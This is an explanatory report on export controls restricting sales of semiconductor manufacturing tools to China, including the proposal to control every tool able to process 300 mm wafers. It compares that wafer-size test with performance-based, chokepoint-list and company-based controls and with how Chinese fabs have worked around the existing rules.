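# Restricting exports of 300-millimetre semiconductor manufacturing tools to China

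## How chips are made, and which tools China may buy now

Chipmaking tools are the machines that build electronic circuits on silicon wafers, the thin polished discs from which chips are made. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sell most of them, and since 2018 the US government has used that position to hold back China's chip industry. In October 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a far wider restriction, under which anyone selling a buyer in China a machine that can process wafers 300 mm (12 inches) across would need a licence, which the government would normally refuse. That proposal is not law. Congress took up narrower bills in 2026, including the MATCH Act. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the Dutch toolmaker ASML was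 still arguing against the act's passage in October. What China can buy today depends on US, Dutch and Japanese rules already in force, which restrict tools according to what a machine does and what kind of chip its owner makes.

### From wafer to chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers. Over roughly three months, it builds as many as several hundred identical chips on each blank wafer, layer by layer. A fab's capacity is usually measured by the number of wafers it can process in a month, and the biggest fabs can process more than 100,000.

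Each layer goes through much the same cycle. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, often by letting gases react on the hot surface. For films that need the most precision, it adds about one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, over the film. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light onto a patterned plate (the mask) and prints a shrunken image of the pattern into the resist, one small field after another. Developer fluid washes away the resist that the light has struck, baring the film beneath. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the bare film, usually with an electrically charged gas.

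In layers that will hold transistors, an ion implanter fires atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how well it conducts, and a burst of heat repairs the damage to the crystal. Cleaning tools remove leftover resist and stray particles, and polishing tools flatten the surface. Before the next film is added, inspection and measurement tools look for defects and check that the new pattern lines up with the one beneath.

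An advanced processor goes round this loop dozens of times, through roughly a thousand steps, so small failures compound. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 percent of the chips unharmed, only about 37 percent would survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). Fabs therefore pay for the best machine they can get at every step. The loop also means that a government can hold a fab back by withholding one kind of machine, provided the fab cannot get it elsewhere. A chokepoint tool is a machine that Chinese firms need and cannot yet make themselves.

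Five toolmakers hold about 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Applied Materials, of California, has the broadest range, with deposition, etching, implantation and polishing machines. Lam Research, also of California, concentrates on etching and deposition. KLA, the third American company, concentrates on inspection and measurement. ASML dominates lithography. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, leads in machines that coat and develop photoresist and competes in etching, deposition and cleaning. Much of the rest of the market belongs to a growing group of Chinese firms and to smaller specialists such as Screen and Kokusai in Japan, ASM International in the Netherlands and SEMES in South Korea. The Chinese market matters to all five of the large toolmakers. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to Zhang.

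### Which chips count as advanced

Logic chips perform calculations, and include the processors in phones and cars and the accelerators that train AI models. The industry sorts them into generations, or nodes, with labels such as 28 nm and 7 nm. The labels no longer match a real dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area. Around the 16/14 nm node, most manufacturers switched from flat transistors to ones that stand up from the surface like fins, which require more demanding deposition and etching.

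DRAM is a computer's working memory. It stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and loses its data when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need in large amounts, is a stack of several DRAM dies joined by vertical wires called through-silicon vias. NAND keeps its data without power and is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives. NAND makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so progress in NAND depends less on finer lithography than on depositing many films of even thickness and etching deep, narrow holes through them.

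The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sets the thresholds for advanced chips in its Export Administration Regulations. A logic chip is advanced if it uses non-planar transistors or is made at the 16/14 nm node or a newer one. NAND memory is advanced if it has 128 layers or more, although secondary accounts sometimes give other figures. DRAM is advanced if it has a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

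Until December 2024, the DRAM test was a production node of 18 nm "half-pitch" or less, half-pitch being half the distance from one line to the next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated its chip features to fall outside the 2022 controls. A standard DRAM cell covers about six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. The newer test, which uses cell area, therefore seems to set almost exactly the same limit, but in a measure that a company cannot easily redefine.

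### Three kinds of lithography

Lithography gets the most attention in export policy because it sets the finest pattern a fab can print in one go. The standard formula is

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process, with a physical floor of 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the better sort use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In a dry scanner that light crosses air on its way to the wafer, and the aperture reaches about 0.93. An immersion scanner holds a film of water between lens and wafer, which lifts the aperture to 1.35. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use light of 13.5 nm and mirrors with an aperture of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.28, the finest half-pitch comes out at about 58 nm for dry, 40 nm for immersion and 11 nm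 for EUV.

A 7 nm chip has lines with a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, which an immersion scanner cannot print in a single exposure. A fab can still make one by multipatterning, which means either splitting a dense pattern into sparser ones and printing them in turn, or using extra deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has no EUV machines and used multipatterning to make 7 nm chips for Huawei, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The method is slow and costly because every additional pass requires more deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring, and separate exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres.

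US and Dutch rules therefore classify immersion scanners by this accuracy of alignment, known as overlay, as well as by resolution. The threshold that matters for China is an overlay of 1.5 nm. Officials told CSIS that the US threshold covers ASML's NXT:2000i and anything better. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fall outside it and are the best lithography machines a Chinese fab can still buy, although since September 2024 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to ship them too.

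### The rules in force

The United States controls tool exports in two ways. The first is a country-wide control, which applies to a type of machine whoever the Chinese buyer is. BIS lists these machines in classes 3B001 and 3B002: EUV scanners, the better immersion scanners, and deposition, etching and other tools that BIS regards as specific to advanced chips. The December 2024 rules added equipment for high-bandwidth memory, including advanced machines for making through-silicon vias. An exporter needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which for a Chinese-owned buyer comes close to a ban.

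The other kind of control depends on what the buyer's factory makes. Most machines in the production loop do the same job for a 28 nm chip and a 7 nm chip, so CSIS calls them "node-agnostic". BIS puts many of them in classes 3B993 and 3B994, which it created in December 2024. Ordinary fabs making mature chips can buy these machines freely, but a separate end-use rule forbids exporters to send almost any American item, including spare parts, to a fab they know makes advanced chips. BIS aimed many of the 2024 additions explicitly at multipatterning.

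Exporters also have to check the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and sites to which BIS restricts sales because of what they do or might do. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entries and marked 16 Chinese entities with a label called Footnote 5. Selling many foreign-made tools to those 16 also requires a US licence under the foreign direct product rule, through which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

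The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it had calibrated these layered controls to target advanced chips without much disruption to commercial supply chains. It acknowledged that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. According to CSIS, one aim of the policy since 2022 has been to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced technology to China.

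A factory-based control works only if the seller knows what happens inside the factory. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived exporters. CSIS also relays a provocative claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that toolmakers were selling China nearly their whole range, because buyers could plausibly say that most tools for 7 nm were for 28 nm. BIS has acted on the same suspicion. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the Chinese firms that BIS put on the Entity List in September 2025 were accused of passing controlled tools to SMIC. CXMT, which leads China's work on high-bandwidth memory, was not on the list at that date and could still buy American tools.

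"US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) also need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when the equipment is foreign and otherwise outside US jurisdiction. Installing or servicing a machine counts as support. BIS narrowed this rule in 2023, mainly to exempt Americans who work for toolmakers in allied countries.

The Dutch and Japanese governments keep their own lists of controlled tools. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch list followed in September 2023, covering the more advanced immersion scanners and some deposition tools, and the government later added older immersion models and some measuring equipment. No EUV machine has ever gone to a Chinese fab, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since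 2019. Both lists restrict tools by type, and neither country has matched the American ban on supplying nearly everything to an advanced fab. The United States also exempts 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, from some of its controls on foreign-made tools. A Chinese fab can therefore often buy a Japanese machine that is not on Japan's list, even if it may not buy the American equivalent.

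The US controls developed in stages. Congress passed the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The first Trump administration then targeted individual companies, adding Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls on whole classes of chips and tools, and limits on US persons. A year later BIS added more types of tool and extended the licensing requirements to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The December 2024 package came last.

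### What changed in 2025 and 2026

BIS has since changed its controls on chips considerably but its controls on tools only a little. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm review, describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the period. BIS added 143 names to the Entity List during 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

The largest change on paper was the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025. Until then, a restriction on a listed company applied only to the names and addresses on the list, so a listed chipmaker could own a fab that was not itself listed. The rule would extend the restriction to any business at least half owned by listed parties. This could matter a good deal for tools, since a listed company can easily set up a new subsidiary to buy machines. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended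 the rule in November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to lapse on 9 November 2026, and many exporters expected the rule to take effect then, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the pause through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended and will take effect in January unless BIS acts again.

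Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, run large plants in China and used to receive American tools there without individual licences, as "validated end-users". The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in August 2025 that it would end this arrangement (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025), and it withdrew the status on 31 December. It said it intended to license what the existing plants need to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades.

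The clearest new restriction on tools came by letter in April 2026. Commerce barred Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and others from shipping certain tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), which relies on Reuters. Such an "is-informed" letter lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on named companies at once, without writing a rule. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, says Commerce acted because a Hua Hong subsidiary had begun developing 7 nm chips at one site in 2025 and planned initial output of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Commerce sent similar letters in 2022 and later turned them into general rules, but it has not yet done so here.

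Enforcement has also become stricter. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed tool shipments. The company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List, and had wrongly treated the finished machines as Korean. The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum.

Other widely reported actions in 2026 did not change the controls on tools. In January BIS eased its licensing policy for certain AI chips. BIS guidance dated 31 May, and reported in June, confirms that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced computing items even at their offices abroad, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry protested within days, and its objection also concerned chips.

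The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes around the subsystems that go into chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to carry out the plan's export provisions and repeal a Biden-era rule on AI chips by the end of September. The repeal came on 19 November, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rest of the new rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, chip shipments through countries such as Malaysia, and checks on chip designers. Neither its summary nor the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) includes chipmaking tools or their subsystems.

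The December 2024 rules, along with the Dutch and Japanese lists, therefore still govern tool sales. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "No" means an exporter may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. The mature-chip column assumes a fab that is not on the Entity List, and the last column assumes a plant that makes advanced memory, like those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

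| Import | Chinese-owned fab, advanced chips | Chinese-owned fab, mature chips only | Foreign-owned fab, advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No | No | Licence needed; no known delivery |
| Immersion scanners, NXT:2000i and better | No | No | Licence needed, case by case |
| Older immersion scanners (NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i) | Dutch licence needed; US policy is against it | Yes, with a Dutch licence | Yes, with a Dutch licence |
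| Dry DUV scanners from the Netherlands or Japan | Largely yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other tools under country-wide control (3B001, 3B002) | No | No | Licence needed, case by case |
| American node-agnostic tools (3B993, 3B994) | No | Yes | Licence needed since 31 December 2025 |
| Dutch and Japanese tools outside those countries' own lists | Largely yes | Yes | Yes |
| American spare parts and servicing | No | Yes | Licence needed; BIS intends to grant it for existing operations |

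## Why wafer size was chosen as the test

The current rules restrict tools by performance and by customer. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed a simpler test, based on whether a machine can process a 300 mm wafer. The committee had spent 11 months gathering sales data from the five toolmakers and concluded that Chinese chipmakers were getting round the existing controls. A wafer-size test would be much harder to evade, but it would also cover much ordinary chip production.

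### What the committee proposed

The second of the committee's nine recommendations asks BIS to place under country-wide control any tool, with related components and consumables, that a fab could use to make advanced or "foundational" chips. The House Select Committee defines foundational logic chips as those above the 16/14 nm node and up to 40 nm, and calls older ones legacy. BIS would apply a presumption of denial. If allied governments did not impose matching controls, it would use the foreign direct product rule to cover their companies' tools as well. The controls "should potentially include" three groups of goods:

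- all tools capable of processing 300 mm wafers
- all the node-agnostic tools in classes 3B993 and 3B994, which BIS has already identified as chokepoints, including older immersion scanners
- more of the components and consumables that go into advanced tools and chips

Under the recommendation, BIS would approve a licence for 300 mm tools only where a Chinese company makes "a substantial quantity of a comparable tool". There is no exemption for foreign-owned fabs in China. According to a footnote, the rule would affect a lot of legacy production, but BIS could allow toolmakers to keep servicing existing legacy plants that pose no major security risk.

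The committee does not explain the exception for comparable tools, but the likely reason is that once Chinese firms make a machine in volume, banning the foreign version denies Chinese fabs little and gives the local maker a protected market. The scope of the exception would depend largely on how BIS defined "comparable" and "substantial". In July 2026 China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) relayed a report that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion scanners. If BIS compared machines by resolution alone, modest production of such scanners might be enough to permit exports of ASML's. If it also compared overlay, speed and reliability, it could be years before the exception applied.

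Chris McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, a statement to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that November, urged Commerce to adopt the same test. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked for a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. The statement does not repeat the exception for comparable tools, though it endorses all the committee's recommendations. McGuire wanted the rule to halt the growth of China's advanced capacity and substantially slow that of its mature capacity.

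A licence requirement on 300 mm tools would amount to a ban only if BIS refused the licences, and that depends largely on how the licensing policy is worded, as SMIC's case shows. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and judged everything else case by case. Over roughly the next four years, two toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates, according to figures the House Select Committee obtained from them. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

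### Why advanced chips need the larger wafer

A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, so a 300 mm wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, the previous standard. The gain in whole chips is larger still, because chips are rectangular and the round edge of the wafer cuts through some of them. A common estimate of the number of whole chips, N, on a wafer of diameter d is

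N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip. The second subtracts the losses at the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square chip.

For a large processor of 600 mm², the formula gives about 91 chips on a 300 mm wafer (117.8 − 27.2) and about 34 on a 200 mm wafer (52.4 − 18.1). The larger wafer therefore holds more than 2.6 times as many, before allowing for defects. For a small chip of 50 mm², the ratio is only about 2.3 (1,319 against 565). Larger chips therefore gain more from the larger wafer, and AI accelerators are among the largest chips made.

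A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, but the extra chips cost relatively little to process. An etching or deposition chamber treats the whole wafer at once, and a 300 mm machine costs less than 2.25 times as much to buy and run as a 200 mm one. Lithography gains less, since a scanner prints one field at a time and a larger wafer has more fields. Chipmakers hoped the move to 300 mm would cut the cost per chip by around 30 percent across a whole fab.

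The industry had enlarged its wafers several times, reaching 200 mm around 1990. The move to 300 mm was expensive enough that chipmakers organised it jointly. In the mid-1990s they set up consortia in the United States and Japan to agree on standard wafers, carriers and loading ports, so that toolmakers would not have to build a different machine for each customer. Infineon began volume production on 300 mm wafers in Dresden at the end of 2001, and Intel followed in 2002.

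For a few years, chipmakers produced leading-edge chips on both 200 mm and 300 mm wafers. AMD, for example, made 90 nm PC processors on 200 mm wafers in Dresden in the mid-2000s. But toolmakers had by then moved their development to 300 mm, and later nodes depended on techniques that arrived on 300 mm lines: immersion lithography in the second half of the 2000s, fin-shaped transistors from about 2011 and EUV from about 2019. Fabs that stayed with 200 mm kept making older kinds of chip, often on second-hand machines.

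According to the House Select Committee, fabs widely use 300 mm wafers at nodes of about 90 nm and below, and use only these wafers for advanced and foundational chips. The size also looks stable. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards 450 mm wafers, but the effort had ended by 2017 and nobody has revived it.

### How hard the rule would be to design around

According to the House Select Committee, a 300 mm control would cover every tool that a fab could use in an advanced line and would be "virtually impossible to design around". This is largely right for an individual machine, because a wafer keeps the same diameter as it passes through more than a hundred different machines, and the carriers, robot arms and vacuum chambers all have to fit it. A toolmaker could escape the control by removing a machine's ability to hold a 300 mm wafer, but the machine would then be useless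 to an advanced fab.

The test is also easy for exporters to apply, because wafer size is in the machine's specification. The end-use rules, by contrast, require the seller to judge what the customer will make with the machine. McGuire argues for country-wide controls partly because they are comparatively easy to implement and leave fewer openings for diversion inside China.

The wafer-size test is less clear for tools that can be converted. "Capable of processing" 300 mm wafers could mean capable when shipped or capable after a refit. Bridge tools, which handle both 200 mm and 300 mm wafers, would plainly need a licence. It is harder to classify a machine that has a chamber large enough for 300 mm wafers but ships with a 200 mm robot and wafer holder. If the buyer could fit the larger parts later, the seller would have complied with a narrow reading of the rule while defeating its purpose.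 BIS could cover any tool that a buyer can readily convert, but it would then have to say how much rebuilding counts as ready conversion.

Wafer size also does not help identify which parts to restrict, because a vacuum pump or radio-frequency generator can serve a machine of either size. BIS would need a separate list of components, as the committee's third group of goods implies. Some essential equipment never touches a wafer, such as the machines that write and inspect photomasks. These work on square glass plates about 15 cm across, and scanners need the finished masks to print chips.

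The committee concedes that a 300 mm rule would cover "many but not all" of the tools in class 3B993, but it doesn't name the ones left out. These omissions may be why it also wants to control the tools on the chokepoint list. Together, the two controls would leave few gaps, but the chokepoint list would bring back the detailed technical descriptions that the wafer-size test was supposed to avoid.

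### The trouble with performance limits

BIS writes most country-wide controls as technical descriptions, often with a numerical threshold, and a toolmaker or its customer can then aim for the permitted side of it. *Litho World & Commerce*, a 2023 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a chip-industry veteran writing as Graphien, traces this problem through the rules on immersion scanners.

In October 2022 BIS restricted scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or less. It calculated resolution with the standard half-pitch formula, but fixed k₁ at 0.35. This gave an immersion scanner a resolution of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm, so it was not restricted. In production, fabs can lower k₁ to about 0.27 and print 38 nm lines on the same machine. The Dutch government used a k₁ of 0.25 in its rules of June 2023, and BIS did the same that October. With that value, every immersion scanner has a calculated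 resolution of about 36 nm, which is below the limit, so the rules have to use overlay instead of resolution to distinguish between models.

Overlay also turned out to be adjustable. The 1.5 nm threshold refers to the alignment error when a single machine prints both layers. Fabs normally send wafers through any of several matched scanners so that production continues when one machine stops, but this nearly doubles the error. According to Graphien, a fab that cares more about the result than the cost can make 7 nm chips with a machine that doesn't meet the threshold. It can print its few most difficult layers on one scanner, run that scanner slowly, take more measurements, and strip and reprint any badly aligned layer. Self-aligned integration makes tight overlay unnecessary by adding process steps that rely on a wide range of older tools.

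In October 2023, BIS tightened the overlay limit for selected fabs to 2.4 nm. Graphien considered this a big improvement, likely to stop those fabs from making 10 nm and 7 nm chips but not 14 nm ones. Graphien also predicted that ASML would respond by shipping the same scanner with software that limited its overlay accuracy, a restriction that a later update could remove. ASML has denied a press report that it was working on lithography tools specific to China.

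Sales figures suggest that buyers move to tools just below a limit. The House Select Committee found that from 2023 to 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Some toolmakers told the committee that their Chinese sales had grown because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers fill earlier Chinese orders. That could explain much of the increase in volume, but hardly the switch between models.

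CXMT's escape from the 2022 DRAM controls is another example. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to the company's own recalculation. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) instead attribute it to a new method of calculating half-pitch in the 2023 rules, and suspect that toolmakers lobbied for the change. They add that CXMT kept the same manufacturing process but relabelled it as 19 nm, after earlier calling it 17 or 18.5 nm. On either account, a small change in definition freed a major customer from the controls, whereas a wafer's diameter can't be reinterpreted in this way.

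In ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher noted that SMIC had made 7 nm chips with tools meant for 14 nm and above. They argued that blanket bans on older equipment would hurt American firms without doing much damage to Chinese innovation, and that the United States should focus on advancing the technology instead. If older tools can make newer chips, an effective performance limit has to cover tools well below the leading edge. Critics and supporters of broad controls disagree about whether such a limit is worth the cost.

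### How tools move between fabs

Entity-based controls avoid the problem of technical thresholds, since they can cover everything a listed company buys. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, BIS intended the Footnote 5 controls to cut off as much of the targets' foreign supply as possible. But entity-based controls work only if tools stay with the company that bought them.

Patel and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it does. At one SMIC site, an enclosed bridge joins two fab buildings, and an automated overhead track can carry wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List because of its work on advanced chips. As of October 2024, the other could import a wide range of foreign tools because it officially ran only older processes. For production purposes the two are effectively one fab, so a wafer could cross to the unlisted building for any step that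 needs an American machine and then return, without any tool having to move.

In other places the unlisted fab is near a listed one. Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips with ties to Huawei. Patel and colleagues found a similar pair in Shenzhen, where the unlisted company Pensun was building next to SMIC. They also point out that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and move the machine later. They estimate that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

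The evidence is circumstantial. Satellite pictures and company records show that sharing would be easy and that the companies have common backers, but they do not show wafers crossing the bridge or machines leaving the warehouse. The suspicion is more credible because industry sources told CSIS about shell companies and deceptive partner firms.

The House Select Committee looked for signs of substitution in the toolmakers' accounts. Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already restricted at the time fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its revenue from all companies on a US restriction list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee infers that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with others doing the same work, which the government listed only later. It does not allege that any sale broke the law. The figures would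 look much the same if the newer fabs had been expanding anyway and their growth had drawn the government's attention, but in either case the tools reached companies that the government soon restricted.

BIS can add fabs to the list, but it tends to do so late. In an appendix to the November 2025 statement, McGuire gave examples of unlisted fabs. They included several Huawei affiliates, some across the street from listed plants, and new SMIC sites that officially work on 28 nm chips but appear to be developing newer ones. McGuire also warned there that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was developing a 7 nm process. Commerce sent its letters halting some shipments to Hua Hong's plants about five months later.

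The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover subsidiaries, but only those at least half owned by a listed company. Chinese firms can cooperate closely without that kind of ownership link. For example, CXMT and a sister company in Beijing share an ultimate owner. When the committee reported, the sister company was on none of the US restriction lists the committee examined, and all five toolmakers were selling to it.

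Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because nobody can control what happens to a machine once it is in the country. This is close to the reasoning behind a country-wide ban, but their proposals are narrower. They recommend monthly updates to the Entity List, checks on neighbouring sites and a presumption that imported tools are for restricted purposes until the buyer proves otherwise.

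A country-wide rule would stop new machines from entering China legally, which would remove the easiest source of diversion. It would not remove the machines already there. In 2024 alone, Chinese customers spent $38 billion on tools and services from the five toolmakers, according to the House Select Committee. A chipmaker could still move older purchases from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm one. The law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to regulate transfers within a foreign country, as the bureau notes in its latest extension of the Affiliates Rule pause. But such a rule would be hard to enforce in a Chinese fab, and the wafer-size test would not make this easier.

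### What the test covers unnecessarily, and what it misses

Most of the world's logic capacity is for nodes older than 16/14 nm, and much of it uses 300 mm wafers. Manufacturers use wafers of this size to make chips for cars, displays, power supplies and cameras. If the only aim is to stop China from making advanced chips, a 300 mm rule covers far more than it needs to. A company opening a 65 nm plant for car controllers would need a licence for almost every machine, even if the plant had no scanner able to print anything finer.

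The wafer-size rule covers more than the advanced and foundational chips that the House Select Committee's recommendation targets. Those chips end at 40 nm, whereas 300 mm production extends to about 90 nm. The committee accepts the overlap because both kinds of production use the same tools. In its view, narrow controls meant to spare older production have restricted advanced production less than they could have, and have let China gain market share in older chips. McGuire sees the wider reach as an advantage because 90 nm is roughly the limit of what China could make with only its own tools, so foreign suppliers would be withholding equipment that China cannot replace. That estimate predates reports of a domestic immersion scanner.

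Patel and colleagues, who also favour much tighter controls, disagree about older chips. They think further restrictions may not work, because China has already built a great deal of capacity and its own toolmakers are capable enough at older nodes. They would still restrict some fabs that make mature chips, but only because those fabs can help make advanced ones. Anyone who shares this view has much less reason to choose a test that covers a 65 nm plant.

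The test also misses many chips for weapons because they do not come from 300 mm wafers, even though the supply of such chips is one of the committee's concerns. Makers of power chips and analogue chips still use 200 mm lines heavily. The radio-frequency chips in modern radars are often gallium nitride or gallium arsenide, and manufacturers usually make them on wafers of 150 mm or less. A ban on 300 mm tools would leave China free to equip factories for all these chips, except where a machine also appeared on the chokepoint list.

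The proposal covers both new and used equipment. Wafer size makes a used 300 mm tool easy to identify but not easy to trace, because the tool may have passed through several owners and dealers in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. None of them has a toolmaker's compliance department or its interest in keeping a US licence.

### Making advanced chips on 200 mm wafers

Chinese fabs could avoid the ban if they could make advanced chips on 200 mm wafers. This is physically possible, because a transistor works the same way whatever the diameter of the wafer, and university laboratories built early fin-shaped transistors on wafers smaller than 200 mm. But a production line needs every one of its tools in the right size, and toolmakers sell immersion and EUV scanners for 300 mm lines only. Many of the most precise deposition, etching and inspection machines have no 200 mm version either.

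Even if a chipmaker managed to assemble such a line, it would get only 34 chips from each wafer, compared with 91 from a 300 mm wafer. It would therefore need about 26,500 of the smaller wafers a month to match a fab that processes 10,000 300 mm wafers. Machines that treat a whole wafer at a time would have to make more than two and a half times as many passes. Scanners would be less affected, because the number of fields to print would stay about the same.

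Cost alone might not deter China. Patel and colleagues believe that its advanced logic fabs already depend on subsidies, and that the sums are tiny compared with what the state has spent on electric vehicles, steel and solar panels. But someone would still have to develop advanced 200 mm tools. A Chinese firm that could build one could build a 300 mm version with roughly the same effort, and would have no reason to choose the smaller size. A foreign firm would have to redesign its product for a market that the US government could close with one amendment.

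The existing country-wide controls would also remain. They restrict many of the most advanced machines by function, so an EUV scanner built for smaller wafers would still be restricted. But if BIS adopted the 300 mm test without the chokepoint list, node-agnostic equipment could avoid the controls. A 200 mm version of an ordinary etcher, for example, would need no country-wide licence. For now, this workaround is a remote possibility, because one such machine is useless without the rest of the production line.

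### Four designs compared

A government that wanted to stop only advanced production could restrict far fewer machines. China has no EUV scanners, so its advanced fabs depend on immersion scanners. A complete ban on those would affect all of these fabs while sparing plants that use only dry lithography. But because the ban would cover only one kind of machine, it would lose much of its effect if the Chinese immersion scanner reported in July proves good enough for volume production. A 300 mm rule would still withhold the etching, deposition and inspection tools that multipatterning requires.

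The MATCH Act combines two of the narrower designs. It would cut China off from immersion scanners and their servicing, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware reported that it would also place comprehensive controls on the CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC groups. The table compares the designs as if each applied to both American and foreign tools.

| Design | What decides whether a tool needs a licence | Effect on advanced fabs | Effect on mature production | Main weakness |
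|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 mm tools | Whether the machine can process a 300 mm wafer | Blocks new purchases of almost every wafer-processing tool | Blocks most new tools for 300 mm lines, from about 90 nm down | Very broad; does not cover parts, mask-making machines or tools already in China |
| All chokepoint tools (3B993 and 3B994, country-wide) | Whether the machine fits a description on BIS's list | Blocks the tools BIS considers hardest for China to replace | Large, because most of the tools also make mature chips | Makers can adjust a product to fall outside a description; BIS must keep the list current |
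| All immersion scanners | The type of machine | Blocks new scanners that 7 nm production needs | Falls mainly on lines from about 45 nm down | Depends on one kind of tool, which China is trying to make and has stockpiled |
| Named companies only | Who the buyer is | Can block every tool, but only for the listed companies | Small outside those companies | Unlisted affiliates, neighbouring fabs and new firms can still buy |

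## Bringing Dutch and Japanese tools under the ban

A licence requirement on American exports does not stop a Dutch or Japanese company from filling the same order. The 300 mm proposal therefore works only if allied governments adopt the ban or the United States enforces it against their companies. The MATCH Act also combines diplomacy and threat, but for a narrower set of tools.

### If only American companies stopped selling

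No American company makes the scanners that 300 mm production lines depend on. The Dutch company ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, and its competitors, Canon and Nikon, are Japanese. For most other steps, a Chinese fab could buy from Tokyo Electron or smaller Japanese and Dutch specialists. American inspection tools would be the hardest to replace, because KLA leads that market by a wide margin.

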